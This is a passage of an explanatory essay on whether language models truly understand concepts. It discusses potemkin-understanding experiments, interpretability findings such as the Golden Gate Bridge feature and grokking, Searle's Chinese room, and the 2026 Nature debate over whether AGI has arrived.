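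The failure rates are high, but they may not all measure a lack of understanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly at recognizing its own examples (a failure rate of 0.61) but had the best result of the nine models at grading its own answers (0.36). OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result at recognizing its examples (0.03) but did poorly at grading (0.66). The two tests therefore can't both be good measures of a single ability.

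Some failures may also be problems of execution. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognized that it had broken the scheme, which suggests that it grasped the rule but failed to carry it out, as the models in the Tower of Hanoi tests often did. This explanation is weaker when a model misjudges a finished example, because judging one requires no long procedure.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. In their view, no one who understood the concept would fail as the models did, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. The researchers partly address this with a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. Its later performance was only modestly better under this stricter requirement.

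The experiment supports only the conclusion that a correct definition was weaker evidence of understanding in these models than examiners usually take it to be in people. The models are too old for their failure rates to describe the models of late 2026. Hills's altered cases are still a good way to test newer models, because a model can easily memorize a definition.

### Signs of understanding inside a network

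Researchers can also look inside a network for the connections that understanding requires. Beckmann and Queloz review findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. They treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input named, described or showed the Golden Gate Bridge, including in other languages. It was strongest only when the input involved that bridge, so it wasn't just a pattern for bridges or landmarks. The pattern also affected Claude's answers. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude described itself as the bridge,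 with an orange colour and suspension cables.

"State-of-the-world" understanding connects concepts to reflect facts, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco. Experiments that interfered with parts of a network suggest that particular layers supply such facts when the relevant concept is active. Principled understanding goes further and finds a rule behind many facts. Evidence for it includes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network's internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

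Clock arithmetic shows how this differs from Block's table. There are 144 ways to add two numbers on a 12-hour clock. A network that has memorized 48 of the answers can give only those 48, while one that has learned the rule can give all 144. Finding the rule in a network's internal computations is better evidence that it isn't just recalling answers than a high score on sums that may have been in its training data.

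Beckmann and Queloz note that memorized text and shallow shortcuts operate alongside the more general mechanisms, sometimes within the same task. This mix could explain part of the potemkin pattern, since a model might recall a definition using one mechanism and judge an example using another. It also makes the question of whether a model "understands" too coarse, because the answer may differ from task to task.

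Searle would not accept this evidence, including the pattern for a bridge, as showing understanding. He imagines a man simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves on water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Beckmann and Queloz draw on theories in which an internal state gets its meaning from the job it does, or from the training that selected it for that job. Their evidence is evidence of meaning only if one accepts a theory of that kind.

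### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who come from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their main reply to the objection that these models lack understanding. Chen and colleagues argue that people infer understanding in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads, and that machines should be judged the same way.

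Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, which Johnson summarizes in an article for the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. They say that the best language models have reached the lower two levels. As evidence for the lowest, Johnson mentions a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

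Chen and colleagues also say in the comment that a general intelligence need not be perfect, have a body or resemble a human brain. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This is close to Hills's test of altered cases. Chen and colleagues don't consider a pocket calculator generally intelligent despite its superhuman arithmetic, which fits their emphasis on breadth.

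Ali Hasan, a philosopher commenting on the Daily Nous report, objected that Chen and colleagues' account of world models conflicts with the Chinese room and that they don't address the conflict. He is right that the two are incompatible, since the room could answer every question about altered circumstances. But this shows only that Chen and colleagues need a reply to Searle, and they can give the systems reply.

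*Nature* later published several responses. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. He argues that nobody can fully explain how human minds work, while engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens. He thinks that mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to understanding. Before calling a system AGI, he wants evidence of cognitive behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

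This standard is odd because engineers could disqualify any machine by explaining it completely. We can also know that a model predicts tokens without knowing how it does so. Beckmann and Queloz make this point about the training objective, and the evidence for grokking suggests that the same objective can produce either memorization or a general rule.

Gary Marcus, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, gave a stronger response. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, Marcus argues that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even photographs they haven't seen before, but this doesn't show that they can reason abstractly about people. The three also describe an experiment in which language models often gave news sources the same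 reliability ratings as human judges. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

The difference found in that experiment is measurable, and it matters in practice because a judge who doesn't notice weak evidence will eventually make avoidable mistakes. It doesn't show that the models understood nothing about reliability. People can be overconfident too, and newer models may behave differently.

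The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the Daily Nous report, raised the lookup table and rejected the accusation of bias against machines. He argued that when people infer intelligence from someone's answers, they rely on knowing that she is human, with a human brain, and isn't getting the answers from her phone, so it is reasonable to use what is known about how a computer produces its answers. His argument gives examiners a reason to find out which tools a system used before they treat its answers as evidence of what it understands, though it doesn't settle whether language models are intelligent.
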